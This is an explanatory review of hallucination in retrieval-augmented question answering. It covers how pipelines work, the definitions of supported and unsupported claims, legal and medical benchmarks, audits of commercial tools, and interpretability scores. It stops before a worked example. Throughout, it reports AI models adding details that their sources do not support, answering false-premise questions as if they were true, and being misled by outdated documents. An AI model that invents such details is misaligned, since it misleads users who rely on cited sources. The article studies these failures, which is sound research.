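# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented question answering: causes, remedies and detection from user feedback

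## What an unsupported detail is and how often it appears

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages in a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer to a question. Companies use RAG for customer support, lawyers use it for legal research, and search engines use it for the summaries at the top of a results page. It is attractive because answers can be based on text that people can check, and because the operator can update the documents without retraining the model.

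The answers nevertheless often contain details that the passages do not support. Suppose a software company runs such a system over its help pages, and a customer asks what the Standard plan includes. The search finds the passage "The Standard plan includes 3 users and 50 GB of storage". The model answers that the plan includes 3 users, 50 GB of storage "and email support within 24 hours". The last part reads as smoothly as the rest, but the passage doesn't mention email support. Researchers usually call this a hallucination, a word that covers several kinds of error. They disagree about the cause. The passages may lack what the customer asked for, the model may add something from its training, or training may have rewarded the model for answering even when information was missing.

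### From documents to answer

A program first cuts every document into chunks of a few hundred words, since whole documents are too long to search precisely. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) used chunks of 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring chunks shared 120 tokens, so that a sentence of ordinary length at a boundary would appear whole in at least one of them. Cuts at a fixed length don't follow the meaning of the text. The civil code they used has short articles, so a single chunk could hold several, only some of them relevant. On the company's help pages, a cut may well put the plan's limits in one chunk and the support terms in the next.

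The retriever ranks the chunks by how well they match the question. A keyword method such as BM25 looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. A vector method converts the question and each chunk into lists of numbers and compares them; texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Keyword search misses a chunk that has "seats" where the customer wrote "users". Vector search may return the description of the Premium plan when the customer asked about the Standard plan, because the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. Many systems run both. *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mala, Gezici and Giannotti) describes several ways to merge the two rankings. One is to score each passage by adding up 1/(ε + r) across the two lists, where r is the passage's rank in each list and ε is a small constant. Another model can then reorder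 the best candidates.

The top chunks, called the context, go into the model's input with the question and, usually, an instruction to answer from them. In the legal tests, the context was ten chunks totaling 6,000 tokens, most of the 8,192 that the most constrained model could handle.

Finally, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the whole input and on stored knowledge, which the model learned in training and can produce without the context (called "parametric knowledge" in the literature). Nothing in this step confines the output to the context, and the instruction is only more text in the input.

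Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, a toolkit for diagnosing such systems, write the pipeline as two functions. The retriever R takes the question q, the documents D and a number k, and returns k chunks. The generator G takes those chunks and the question, and returns the answer m:

chunks = R(q, D, k)

m = G(chunks, q)

The documents appear only in the first line, so the generator has no access to a passage that the retriever missed. G also contains stored knowledge, which neither line shows, so m can include details that do not come from any chunk.

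### Support and truth

Judging the answer about the Standard plan as a whole would hide that most of it is supported. Researchers therefore break answers into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. The example has three claims: 3 users, 50 GB of storage, and email support within 24 hours. A stricter reader might split the last into two, that email support exists and that replies arrive within 24 hours, and such choices affect the error count.

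The context supports a claim if it states or implies it. "More than one person can use the plan" is supported because the passage implies it. A contradicted claim is one that the context rules out, such as "5 users". The promise of email support is an unsupported detail because the context neither states nor implies it, but doesn't rule it out. An answer is faithful when the context supports every claim in it, so this one detail makes the example unfaithful.

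Under all of these definitions, whether a claim is supported depends on the context, not on whether the claim is true. Both supported and unsupported claims are sometimes true and sometimes false.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The context supports the claim** | "3 users", and the company allows three | "3 users", but the company now allows two and nobody has updated the page |
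| **The context does not support the claim** | "Email support within 24 hours", and the company does offer it | "Email support within 24 hours", but the plan comes without support |

The lower left cell causes most of the confusion. The customer gets correct information and may never have reason to complain, but nobody could have confirmed it from the passage. The model may have learned it from the company's website during training, or may have produced a phrase that is common in descriptions of software plans. Someone who has only the answer and the context can tell whether a detail is supported (its row in the table), but needs another source to tell whether it is correct (its column).

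Authors use "hallucination" to mean either a false statement or an unsupported one. In the medical literature of 2026, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reserves the word for factually incorrect statements, while *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* applies it to output that the source materials do not support. A true but unsupported promise of email support is a hallucination only under the second definition. Ru and colleagues combine the two, counting a claim as hallucination only if it appears in no retrieved chunk and is also wrong according to a reference answer. If it appears in no chunk but is right, they call it "self-knowledge". The share of claims without support is therefore the sum of their hallucination and self-knowledge figures.

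The labels in common use for errors of support go back to *RAGTruth* (2024), by Niu, Wu and colleagues, a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses in which annotators marked the faulty words. It has four categories:

- Evident conflict: the answer plainly contradicts the context, as "5 users" would.
- Subtle conflict: a change of wording alters the sense. "Recommended for 3 users" turns a limit into advice.
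- Evident introduction of baseless information: the answer adds a fact without any basis in the context, such as the email support.
- Subtle introduction of baseless information: the answer adds an inference or an opinion, for instance that the plan is "ideal for small teams".

Niu and colleagues also labelled additions that may be true as "implicit truth", but still counted them as errors because they reasoned that models often get detailed facts wrong and that stored knowledge goes out of date. Their figures therefore measure faithfulness. For question answering, they took 989 questions about daily life, supplied three passages with each, and collected answers from six models. Of the 5,934 answers, 29.1% contained at least one error, and baseless additions were far more common than conflicts. GPT-4 gave 48 faulty answers to the 989 questions, while the smallest Llama 2 model gave 510. Longer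 answers had more errors, and the errors tended to fall near the end, which is also where the email support appears. Across the whole collection, two annotators agreed on whether there was an error in 91.8% of responses, but agreed on which words were at fault only 78.8% of the time.

### Two ways to count

The 29.1% is an answer-level rate, the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are unsupported or contradicted. For the Standard-plan answer alone, the claim-level rate is one in three and the answer-level rate is 100%.

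The length of the answers connects the two. Let p be the probability that a given claim is faulty, and suppose that errors strike claims independently. A single claim is then sound with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in an answer are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The answer-level rate is what remains:

A = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1.5% and three claims, as in the example, 4.4% of answers would contain an error. With the same p and 17.9 claims, about 24% would. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports these values of p and claims per answer for GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval on questions about European data protection law. It found errors in 20.1% of answers, a little below the prediction. On civil law, the same system had a claim-level rate of 1.2% and averaged 7.5 claims per answer. The formula predicts errors in 8.7% of those answers,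 and the observed rate was 8.3%.

The formula is much less accurate for weak systems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a claim-level error rate of 17.9% on civil law, with 6.1 claims per answer. If errors were independent, 70% of its answers would contain at least one, but the observed figure was 45.8%. One reason is probably that errors cluster, because several claims go wrong together when the retriever brings back the wrong articles. Another is that the predicted share rises more slowly as the number of claims grows, so its average over short and long answers is lower than its value at the average length.

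Without assuming that errors are independent, we can only bound the answer-level rate. If every answer has n claims, the rate is lowest when the errors are concentrated in as few answers as possible, where it equals p. It is highest when they are spread across as many answers as possible, where it equals np or 100%, whichever is smaller. At a claim-level rate of 1.5% and 18 claims per answer, anywhere from 1.5% to 27% of answers could contain an error. A claim-level rate published without the number of claims per answer therefore gives little idea of how many customers receive a flawed answer.

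### Eight systems on two bodies of law

The legal study, dated August 2026, is among the most detailed recent measurements. It uses 317 questions, 149 in English on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 drafted the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert reviewed them. The study tests eight systems, combining each of two retrievers (BM25, a keyword method, and E5, a vector method) with each of four models.

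| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level rate | GDPR: answer-level rate | Civil law: claims per answer | Civil law: claim-level rate | Civil law: answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
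| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 with BM25 performed best overall, although on the GDPR it tied with two other systems at the answer level, with errors in 20.1% of answers. GPT-4 with E5 matched that rate despite having twice the claim-level error rate, because it wrote far fewer claims. The worst system on each body of law used Llama, with errors in 48.3% of answers on the GDPR (with E5) and 45.8% on civil law (with BM25). The choice of retriever had a large effect, but neither was always better. GPT-5 did much worse with E5 than with BM25 on both bodies of law, whereas Mixtral's answer-level error rate on civil law fell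 from 41.1% to 13.7% when E5 replaced BM25.

Across all eight systems, 654 answers were faulty, and 397 of them, about 61%, had exactly one bad claim. The Standard-plan answer, which is mostly right with one addition, is therefore typical of the faulty answers. GPT-5 with E5 produced the answer with the most bad claims, nine.

Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 questions that an outside legal expert had written by hand, half on each body of law. They concluded that the main trends held, which seems too generous. GPT-4 with E5 was now clearly best, with faulty answers to 4.2% of the GDPR questions and 8.5% of the civil-law ones. The rates for GPT-5 with BM25, which had done best before, rose to 22.5% and 33.8%, and on civil law it did no better than Llama with E5. With 71 questions for each body of law, one answer moves a rate by 1.4 percentage points, so chance alone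 can hardly explain a jump from 8.3% to 33.8%. Rankings from machine-drafted questions may not carry over to questions that people write.

The systems did badly on questions with a false premise in both rounds. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when the regulation contains no such requirement. A customer who asks how quickly the Standard plan's phone support responds poses the same problem if the plan has no phone support. Many models answer such questions as if the premise were true. The first round had only 13 of them, too few for firm conclusions, although Mixtral with BM25 made an error on all five about civil law. The expert's set had 26 on the GDPR alone, and all six systems did worse on these than on general research questions. The error rate of GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 15.6% to 30.8%. Results on civil law were mixed,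 with the two GPT-4 systems doing slightly better on false premises than on general questions.

Das and colleagues define a hallucinated claim as one that is neutral (neither supported nor contradicted) or contradictory. But their claim-level figures match, for all eight systems and both bodies of law, the "hallucination" column in the benchmark paper they published in May. That paper follows the RAGChecker definition, which requires a claim to be absent from both the retrieved chunks and the reference answer, so details that are correct but unsupported do not count. The reported rates therefore reflect both faithfulness and truth, and they would be higher if they measured faithfulness alone. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, another 8.6% of claims were correct but in no chunk, which raises the unsupported share from 5.6% to about 14%. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, the published components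 do not add up, and they imply an unsupported share of either 3% or 9%, depending on which of them one uses.

The study also gives "strict" rates, which are meant to count only contradicted claims. These are often higher than the ordinary rates, which would be impossible if strict errors were a subset of ordinary ones. For GPT-5 with BM25 on civil law, the strict answer-level rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. The two counts probably compare claims against different texts. A claim that contradicts the reference answer but appears in a retrieved chunk would then count as a strict error but not an ordinary one. This is a guess, because the paper does not say which text it uses to test for contradiction.

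A stronger reason to set the strict rates aside is that the checker, the program that compares claims with the context, often mislabels contradictions. In the benchmark paper, Das and colleagues compared its labels with a legal expert's judgement. The expert found 7 contradicted claims among 453 on the GDPR. The checker identified one of them and wrongly marked close to forty other claims as contradicted. On civil law it identified 8 of 24, and about three quarters of its contradiction labels were wrong. Its "neutral" label was more accurate, at 68% correct on the GDPR and 53% on civil law. Some of this error also affects the ordinary rates. They are accurate enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but a difference of a few points between two systems means little.

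All four models are also old. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the other three from 2024 or earlier, so the table gives no estimate for a system built at the end of 2026.

### Audits of products in use

Controlled tests like these don't show how commercial products behave, with their larger collections and extra processing. The best-known audit of such products is now out of date. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three research tools. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that produced errors. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. Its tool, Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each gave hallucinated answers to more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for one in three. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words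 against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make an error.

In the audit, lawyers marked a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something that the source does not support. They deliberately judged the retriever and the model together, by the law in force, rather than measuring faithfulness to the retrieved passages. An answer that relied faithfully on an overruled case was therefore an error. The rates also depend on how often a tool declined to answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62% of the questions and accurate ones to about 20%. About one in six of all its answers were hallucinated, but the share was nearly half among those that were either accurate or hallucinated.

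A citation can link to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health information, distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the specific claim. It cites SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical answers, in which answers with valid links were not always fully supported by their sources, even when the model used retrieval.

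OpenAI's figures show how much the answer-level rate depends on what counts as an error. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and had another model look for factual errors. The test measured only whether claims were true. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of claims from GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for its predecessor, o3. At about 7.5 claims per response, GPT-5's claim-level rate would mean that about 29% of responses contained at least one error if errors were independent. The reported 4.8% is lower at least partly because it excludes minor errors, which the 4.5% includes. Human reviewers agreed with the grading model on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and judged that the grading model tended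 to be better than the humans at finding errors.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, audited the AI Overviews, or summaries, that Google shows above its search results. The New York Times requested the audit, which used questions from SimpleQA, a set of some 4,000 short factual queries. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each overview contained the correct answer, and its own checker to test whether the cited passages supported every claim. In early 2026, when the overviews ran on Google's Gemini 3 model, about 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. About 52% contained the correct answer but also made at least one claim that the cited text did not support. The sources supported 67% of individual claims.

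In this audit, "correct" refers only to the fact that the question asked for. An overview that named the right year but surrounded it with false details could still count toward the 91%. The support figure is also uncertain, because nobody outside Google knows what context the model received. Oumi compared the overviews with the fragments that Google cited, so some of the missing support may be elsewhere on the same pages or in sources that Google did not list. The checker is also Oumi's own product, and its hand-checked sample of accurate overviews numbered 25. These problems matter less for a comparison over time, as long as Google cited sources the same way throughout. Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers without full support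 rose from 37% to 56% between the two runs, while accuracy improved.

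## First explanation: the retrieved passages lack the answer

One explanation is that the retriever causes most added details. In this view, the customer's question touched on support, no chunk in the context covered it, and the model made up a plausible detail.

This explanation is correct only if the model, given the right passage, would have repeated it and added nothing of its own. Showing that the retrieved passages don't support a detail is not enough, because that is true of every unsupported detail by definition. Researchers can test the explanation by changing the retriever while keeping the model the same.

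Retrievers fail often enough to make this explanation plausible. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts judge the top 16 passages that a typical pipeline returned for each of 200 medical questions. Only 21.8% of the passages held any fact essential to a good answer, and for 31% of the questions none did. The experts rated 68% of GPT-4o's responses factual without retrieval, but only 62% with it. When Llama 3.1 8B cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were factual, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one, although for GPT-4o the gap was only two points. Outside medicine, *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) attributes 149 of a question-answering system's failures (74.5% of those examined) to the retriever finding no document with the necessary evidence.

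### Where the answer gets lost

Sometimes the collection holds the right passage but the retriever misses it, often because the question and the document use different words. *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) examines 1,039 questions that Korean citizens sent to the finance ministry, along with the officials' replies. For 52–56% of the questions, depending on the method, the retriever's top 200 results included none of the laws the officials had cited. Citizens describe their problem in everyday language, while statutes use technical terms.

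A passage can also drop out after the retriever has found it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The retriever found the passages for both defendants, but the reranker placed one below the cutoff. The model named the defendant who received four years, although the other received eight.

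Splitting documents into chunks can cause problems before retrieval begins. In another example from Leung and colleagues, a cut fell right after the sentence that described a travel company's new product as an online booking platform. The next chunk began with "this user-friendly platform", and the model replied that the documents did not specify which platform it was, rather than inventing an answer. On the software company's help pages, a cut between the heading "Standard plan" and the line "Email support: replies within two working days" would leave the second chunk without the plan's name. The retriever would then be unlikely to return that chunk, and the model might make up a response time.

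Outdated passages cause a different kind of error. If an old help page still lists email support that the Standard plan no longer includes, an answer that repeats it is faithful to the page but false. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which medical guidance, law, software documentation or platform policy had reversed. They counted how often one outdated document turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. With GPT-5.5, this happened to 74 of 83 medical answers. A Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%, even without an instruction to trust the document. Adding dates to the prompt helped little, but the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases tested once the prompt explicitly stated when the old rule had stopped applying.

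If the retriever returns both an old page and its replacement, the passages conflict. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, reports that accuracy fell substantially when outdated passages appeared beside current ones, and that outdated passages alone did more harm than having no relevant passage. If one page gives a limit of three users and the other gives five, each answer is supported by one passage and contradicted by the other, and the model may not mention the disagreement.

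The remaining possibility is that the passage is on topic but lacks the answer, which best fits the promise of email support. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) asked small open models which disease a drug treats, with "not enough information" among the options. Some pages discussed the drug without naming the disease or anything close to it. Others named only a broader family, such as hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia. Qwen2.5 7B declined 83.8% of the questions when the page named nothing close to the disease and 55.3% when it named the broader family. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, only 45–59% of the answers based on the name of a broader family were correct.

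These questions might have differed in difficulty, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited pages that did name the disease. Replacing the disease's name with its family's name made the models decline to answer 17.4 percentage points less often than deleting the sentence did. The multiple-choice format probably made guessing easier, since without options no model gave the exact disease from a page that named only the family. Still, the help pages could easily contain a similarly general statement, such as "All paid plans come with customer support". That statement doesn't specify how customers get support or how fast, and "email support within 24 hours" fills in both details.

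### Changing the retriever and keeping the model

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, March 2026) comes close to the experiment needed to test this explanation. It uses 4,876 passages from a reference book on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Legal experts wrote 100 questions, each built around one passage, with reference answers. Butler and Butler paired each of three retrievers with each of two models and measured whether the model's answer agreed with the reference answer, whether the retrieved passages supported the model's answer, and whether the retriever had found the intended passage.

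| Model | Retriever | Correct | Supported by the passages | Intended passage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 Embedder (Isaacus) | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text Embedding 3 Large (OpenAI) | 77% | 96% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 (Google) | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 Embedder (Isaacus) | 93% | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text Embedding 3 Large (OpenAI) | 76% | 87% | 52% |
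| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 (Google) | 73% | 82% | 53% |

Replacing OpenAI's retriever with Kanon 2 raised average correctness by 17.5 points, while replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it by 1.6. The Butlers conclude that performance depends mainly on retrieval.

The retriever and the model had about equal effects on support, the measure that bears on added details. Kanon 2 beat the other retrievers by 4.5 and 9 points on average, and Gemini beat GPT-5.2 by 5.6. But the choice of retriever mattered much more for GPT-5.2 than for Gemini. GPT-5.2's share of unsupported answers fell from 18% to 3% when Kanon 2 replaced Google's retriever, much as the retrieval explanation predicts, while Gemini's stayed between 4% and 8% with every retriever. With OpenAI's retriever, Gemini lacked the intended passage for 48 of the 100 questions, yet it gave only 4 unsupported answers across all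 100. Its errors mostly came from relying on passages that did not settle the question, so poor retrieval led to wrong answers but few unsupported ones.

The study also assigns each error to one cause by checking in a fixed order. If the passages don't support the answer, it counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct. If they support it but it is wrong, it counts as a retrieval error when the retriever missed the intended passage and a reasoning error otherwise. Because the check for support comes first, an invented answer counts as a hallucination even when the retriever missed the passage, so the scheme cannot show that retrieval caused the hallucinations. The evidence for that comes from comparing retrievers. Kanon 2's hallucination rate was 6.75 points lower than the average of the other retrievers.

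The Butlers have a commercial interest in this result. They founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark, as they disclose in the paper. They also designed the questions to share as few words as possible with the passages, which makes retrieval harder and allows larger differences between retrievers. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own, though the Butlers found its grading 99% accurate in an internal check. They have published the data and code, so a competitor could repeat the test.

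### Sufficient context

Finding the intended passage is a rough measure, since other passages may also answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a more direct one. Let Q be the question and C the context. Then:

(Q, C) is sufficient if and only if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q, given the information in C.

"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. The context must allow a definite answer, but that answer need not be true, so an outdated page can be sufficient. Context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

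Two of their examples show that context is sufficient when the model can combine stated facts to reach the answer without assuming a missing link. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. It would if the context also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there.

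The passage about 3 users and 50 GB is sufficient for the question "What does the Standard plan include?" because it allows a definite answer, but it is insufficient for "How quickly does support reply on the Standard plan?". Sufficiency is a property of a question and its context together, while support is a property of a single claim, so a model with sufficient context can still add an unsupported detail.

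To apply the definition to many questions, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each context. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The researchers also used the human labels to break down several 2024 models' answers to these cases. "Wrong" here means that an answer disagreed with the reference answer.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
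|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The context was sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52. When the table's figures are converted into counts, insufficient context accounts for 19 of Claude's 21 wrong answers and 21 of Gemini's 30, but only 8 of GPT-4o's 16. The share of errors that retrieval explains therefore depended heavily on the model, as in the legal benchmark.

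On three larger sets of questions, the large models again did well when the context was sufficient, and often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not. They were still right in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient context, so a system that always declined in those cases would lose many correct answers. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, some came from stored knowledge, and some reflect labelling errors. A correct answer from stored knowledge counts as a success in this study even though the context does not support it, so the "wrong" columns understate how often insufficient context led to unsupported claims.

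### Models of 2026

The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is an August 2026 test of three commercial systems. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and loaded all the documents into each system. For 18 questions, it turned out that none of the documents contained the answer, so the right response was to decline. Over three attempts at each of these questions, OpenAI's system with GPT-5.4 answered 22.2% of the time, CustomGPT.ai's system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 16.7%, and Google's system with Gemini 3 Flash answered 98.1%, even though its prompt included instructions for declining.

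Gemini answered 53 of these questions and got 33 right, presumably from stored knowledge. The other 20 answers gave Gemini a wrong-answer rate of 37%, compared with about 2.4% when the collection contained the answer. For CustomGPT.ai's system, the rates were about 6% and 2%. Wrong answers were thus more common when the documents lacked the answer, but the size of the increase depended on how readily the system declined to answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reports that many models wrote plausible but unsupported content when the evidence was insufficient.

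CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, and its system answered least often, although 18 questions are too few to distinguish its result from OpenAI's. The researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Their test shows whether the collection contained the answer, but the retrieved passages can lack an answer that the collection contains. On questions whose answers were in the collection, nearly all wrong answers from the Google and CustomGPT.ai systems came with retrieved passages. The researchers infer that these passages did not settle the question, but their records for the full test show only that passages were retrieved.

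### Errors that good passages leave behind

Every model in the table from Joren and colleagues still made errors when it had sufficient context, so missing passages cannot be the whole cause. Labelling mistakes by Gemini cannot explain these errors, because people labelled those cases. A defender of the retrieval explanation can reply that some of these answers were faithful to the source and counted as wrong because the reference answer conflicted with it. Joren and colleagues confirm that this happened, but they also found models that had all the necessary facts and combined them badly.

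A newer model shows the same mixture. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) tests conversational agents that work from a document collection. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 18–25% of the tasks when it had to search and about 40% when it was given the right documents, so most tasks remained unsolved even then. These are failures of whole tasks, though, and many may involve no invented detail.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, challenge this explanation more directly. They split 1,500 medical questions into about 11,000 smaller ones and report that models overrode relevant evidence in 28.4% of cases, while evidence was missing in only 7.0%. But they counted evidence as overridden when a model failed using the passages alone and succeeded when it could also use stored knowledge. A model would show the same pattern if the passages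 were on topic but lacked the answer. Their figures for missing evidence are also hard to believe, at 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini, because all three models used the same retriever. The 28.4% may therefore include many retrieval failures.

The Korean legal study by Kim and Lee seems to go further, suggesting that better retrieval makes answers worse. They tested combinations of three retrievers, two rerankers and two models, and used regression to relate answer quality to two scores. Recall@200 is the share of relevant laws in the retriever's top 200 results. NDCG@20 is higher when relevant laws rank near the top of the 20 that the model receives. Answers were generally better when NDCG@20 was higher, but tended to be worse when recall was higher. In one setup with GPT-4o, full recall was associated with 73% lower odds of a correct answer than no recall.

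This result weakens the retrieval explanation less than it seems to. The model received only 20 laws, so recall over 200 mostly describes text it never saw. At a given NDCG@20, higher recall may mean that the retriever found relevant laws but the reranker left them below the cutoff. The recall effect is also weak. Only 4 of its 36 coefficients are statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two, compared with 18 of 36 for NDCG@20. The result is still a reason not to add passages indiscriminately. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests that retrieving more evidence makes it easier to include the answer but can make the answer harder for the model to use.

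Kim and Lee also attribute 71–73% of GPT-4o's errors to misinterpreting the law and only 26–28% to retrieval. They had GPT-4o assign these causes from the question, its own answer and the official's answer. GPT-4o was not shown the retrieved laws, so it could not check whether they included the right one, and the percentages are weak evidence of how often retrieval failed.

Missing answers account less well for the unsupported claims that models add when the passages do contain the answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot from November, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B questions in three parts, with reference material that often covered only some of them. When the material lacked the answer, Claude made unsupported claims 71% of the time and Llama 90%. When it contained the answer, both still added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts, just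 as the model in the Standard-plan example gave the right limits and then promised email support. With a stricter grading model, the rate of these additions was 56% for Claude and 41% for Llama.

The difference gives the retrieval explanation some support, since both graders found many more unsupported claims about missing information. But Mohammadi also repeated the test with one added instruction, to answer only from the material and say when it did not cover something. Unsupported claims about the missing parts fell from 71% to 0% for Claude and from 90% to 6% for Llama. The material had the same gaps in both runs, so a gap alone is not enough to make a model invent a detail.

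## Second explanation: the model mixes in what it learned in training

In Mohammadi's pilot, both models added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts whose answers were in the material. Missing passages can't explain these additions, which may instead come from what the models learned in training. Most descriptions of software plans in the training data probably mention some form of support alongside users and storage. So after writing "3 users, 50 GB of storage and", a model is likely to continue with a phrase about support, even if the passage never mentions it.

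If the model mixes in what it learned in training, unsupported details would sound natural because they follow familiar patterns, and many would be true because those patterns usually hold. Even a perfect retriever would not remove them, because it improves the context but doesn't change what the model learned. An operator can't switch off stored knowledge either, since the model needs it to interpret "GB" and to write sentences. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that pushing a model to rely on the context can help, but does harm on tasks that require stored knowledge.

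Researchers can test this explanation in models whose internal workings are public. If it is right, the parts of the model that supply learned associations should contribute more to unsupported details than to supported ones. That would only be a correlation, so it would be stronger evidence if weakening those parts led to fewer unsupported details.

### How context and training meet inside the model

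Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each position in the text by a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network, and adds their outputs to the state. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and chooses the next token. Because the heads and feed-forward networks all add to the same state, researchers can estimate what each contributes.

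Attention heads fetch information from earlier positions, including the context. Some of them, the copying heads, make the tokens they fetch more likely to appear in the output, which is how "50" can get from the passage into the answer. Feed-forward networks work on one position at a time and add associations from training, so a list of users and storage might raise the probability of "support". But their output also depends on the context, because their input already includes what the heads fetched.

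### Scoring the two contributions

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, devised a score for each contribution and tested both on Llama 2 7B with the annotated answers in RAGTruth. For the context, they take the 10% of context tokens to which a head gives the most attention and average their final-layer states into a single list, e. They compare e with x, the final-layer state at the current position in the answer:

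E = (e · x) / (|e| |x|)

E is close to 1 when the model is writing something similar in meaning to what the head picked out.

For stored knowledge, they convert the state into next-token probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward network, as if the later layers did not exist. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

P = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

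P is 0 if the network leaves the prediction unchanged and 1 if it replaces it completely. The hallucination score combines the two:

H = α ΣP − β ΣE

The first sum covers the later feed-forward networks whose scores correlate with hallucination, and the second covers the copying heads. A regression on annotated answers sets the positive weights α and β. An answer's score is the average of H over its tokens.

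The made-up numbers below show the calculation for one head and one feed-forward network, with α = 2, β = 1 and only two candidate tokens at each point.

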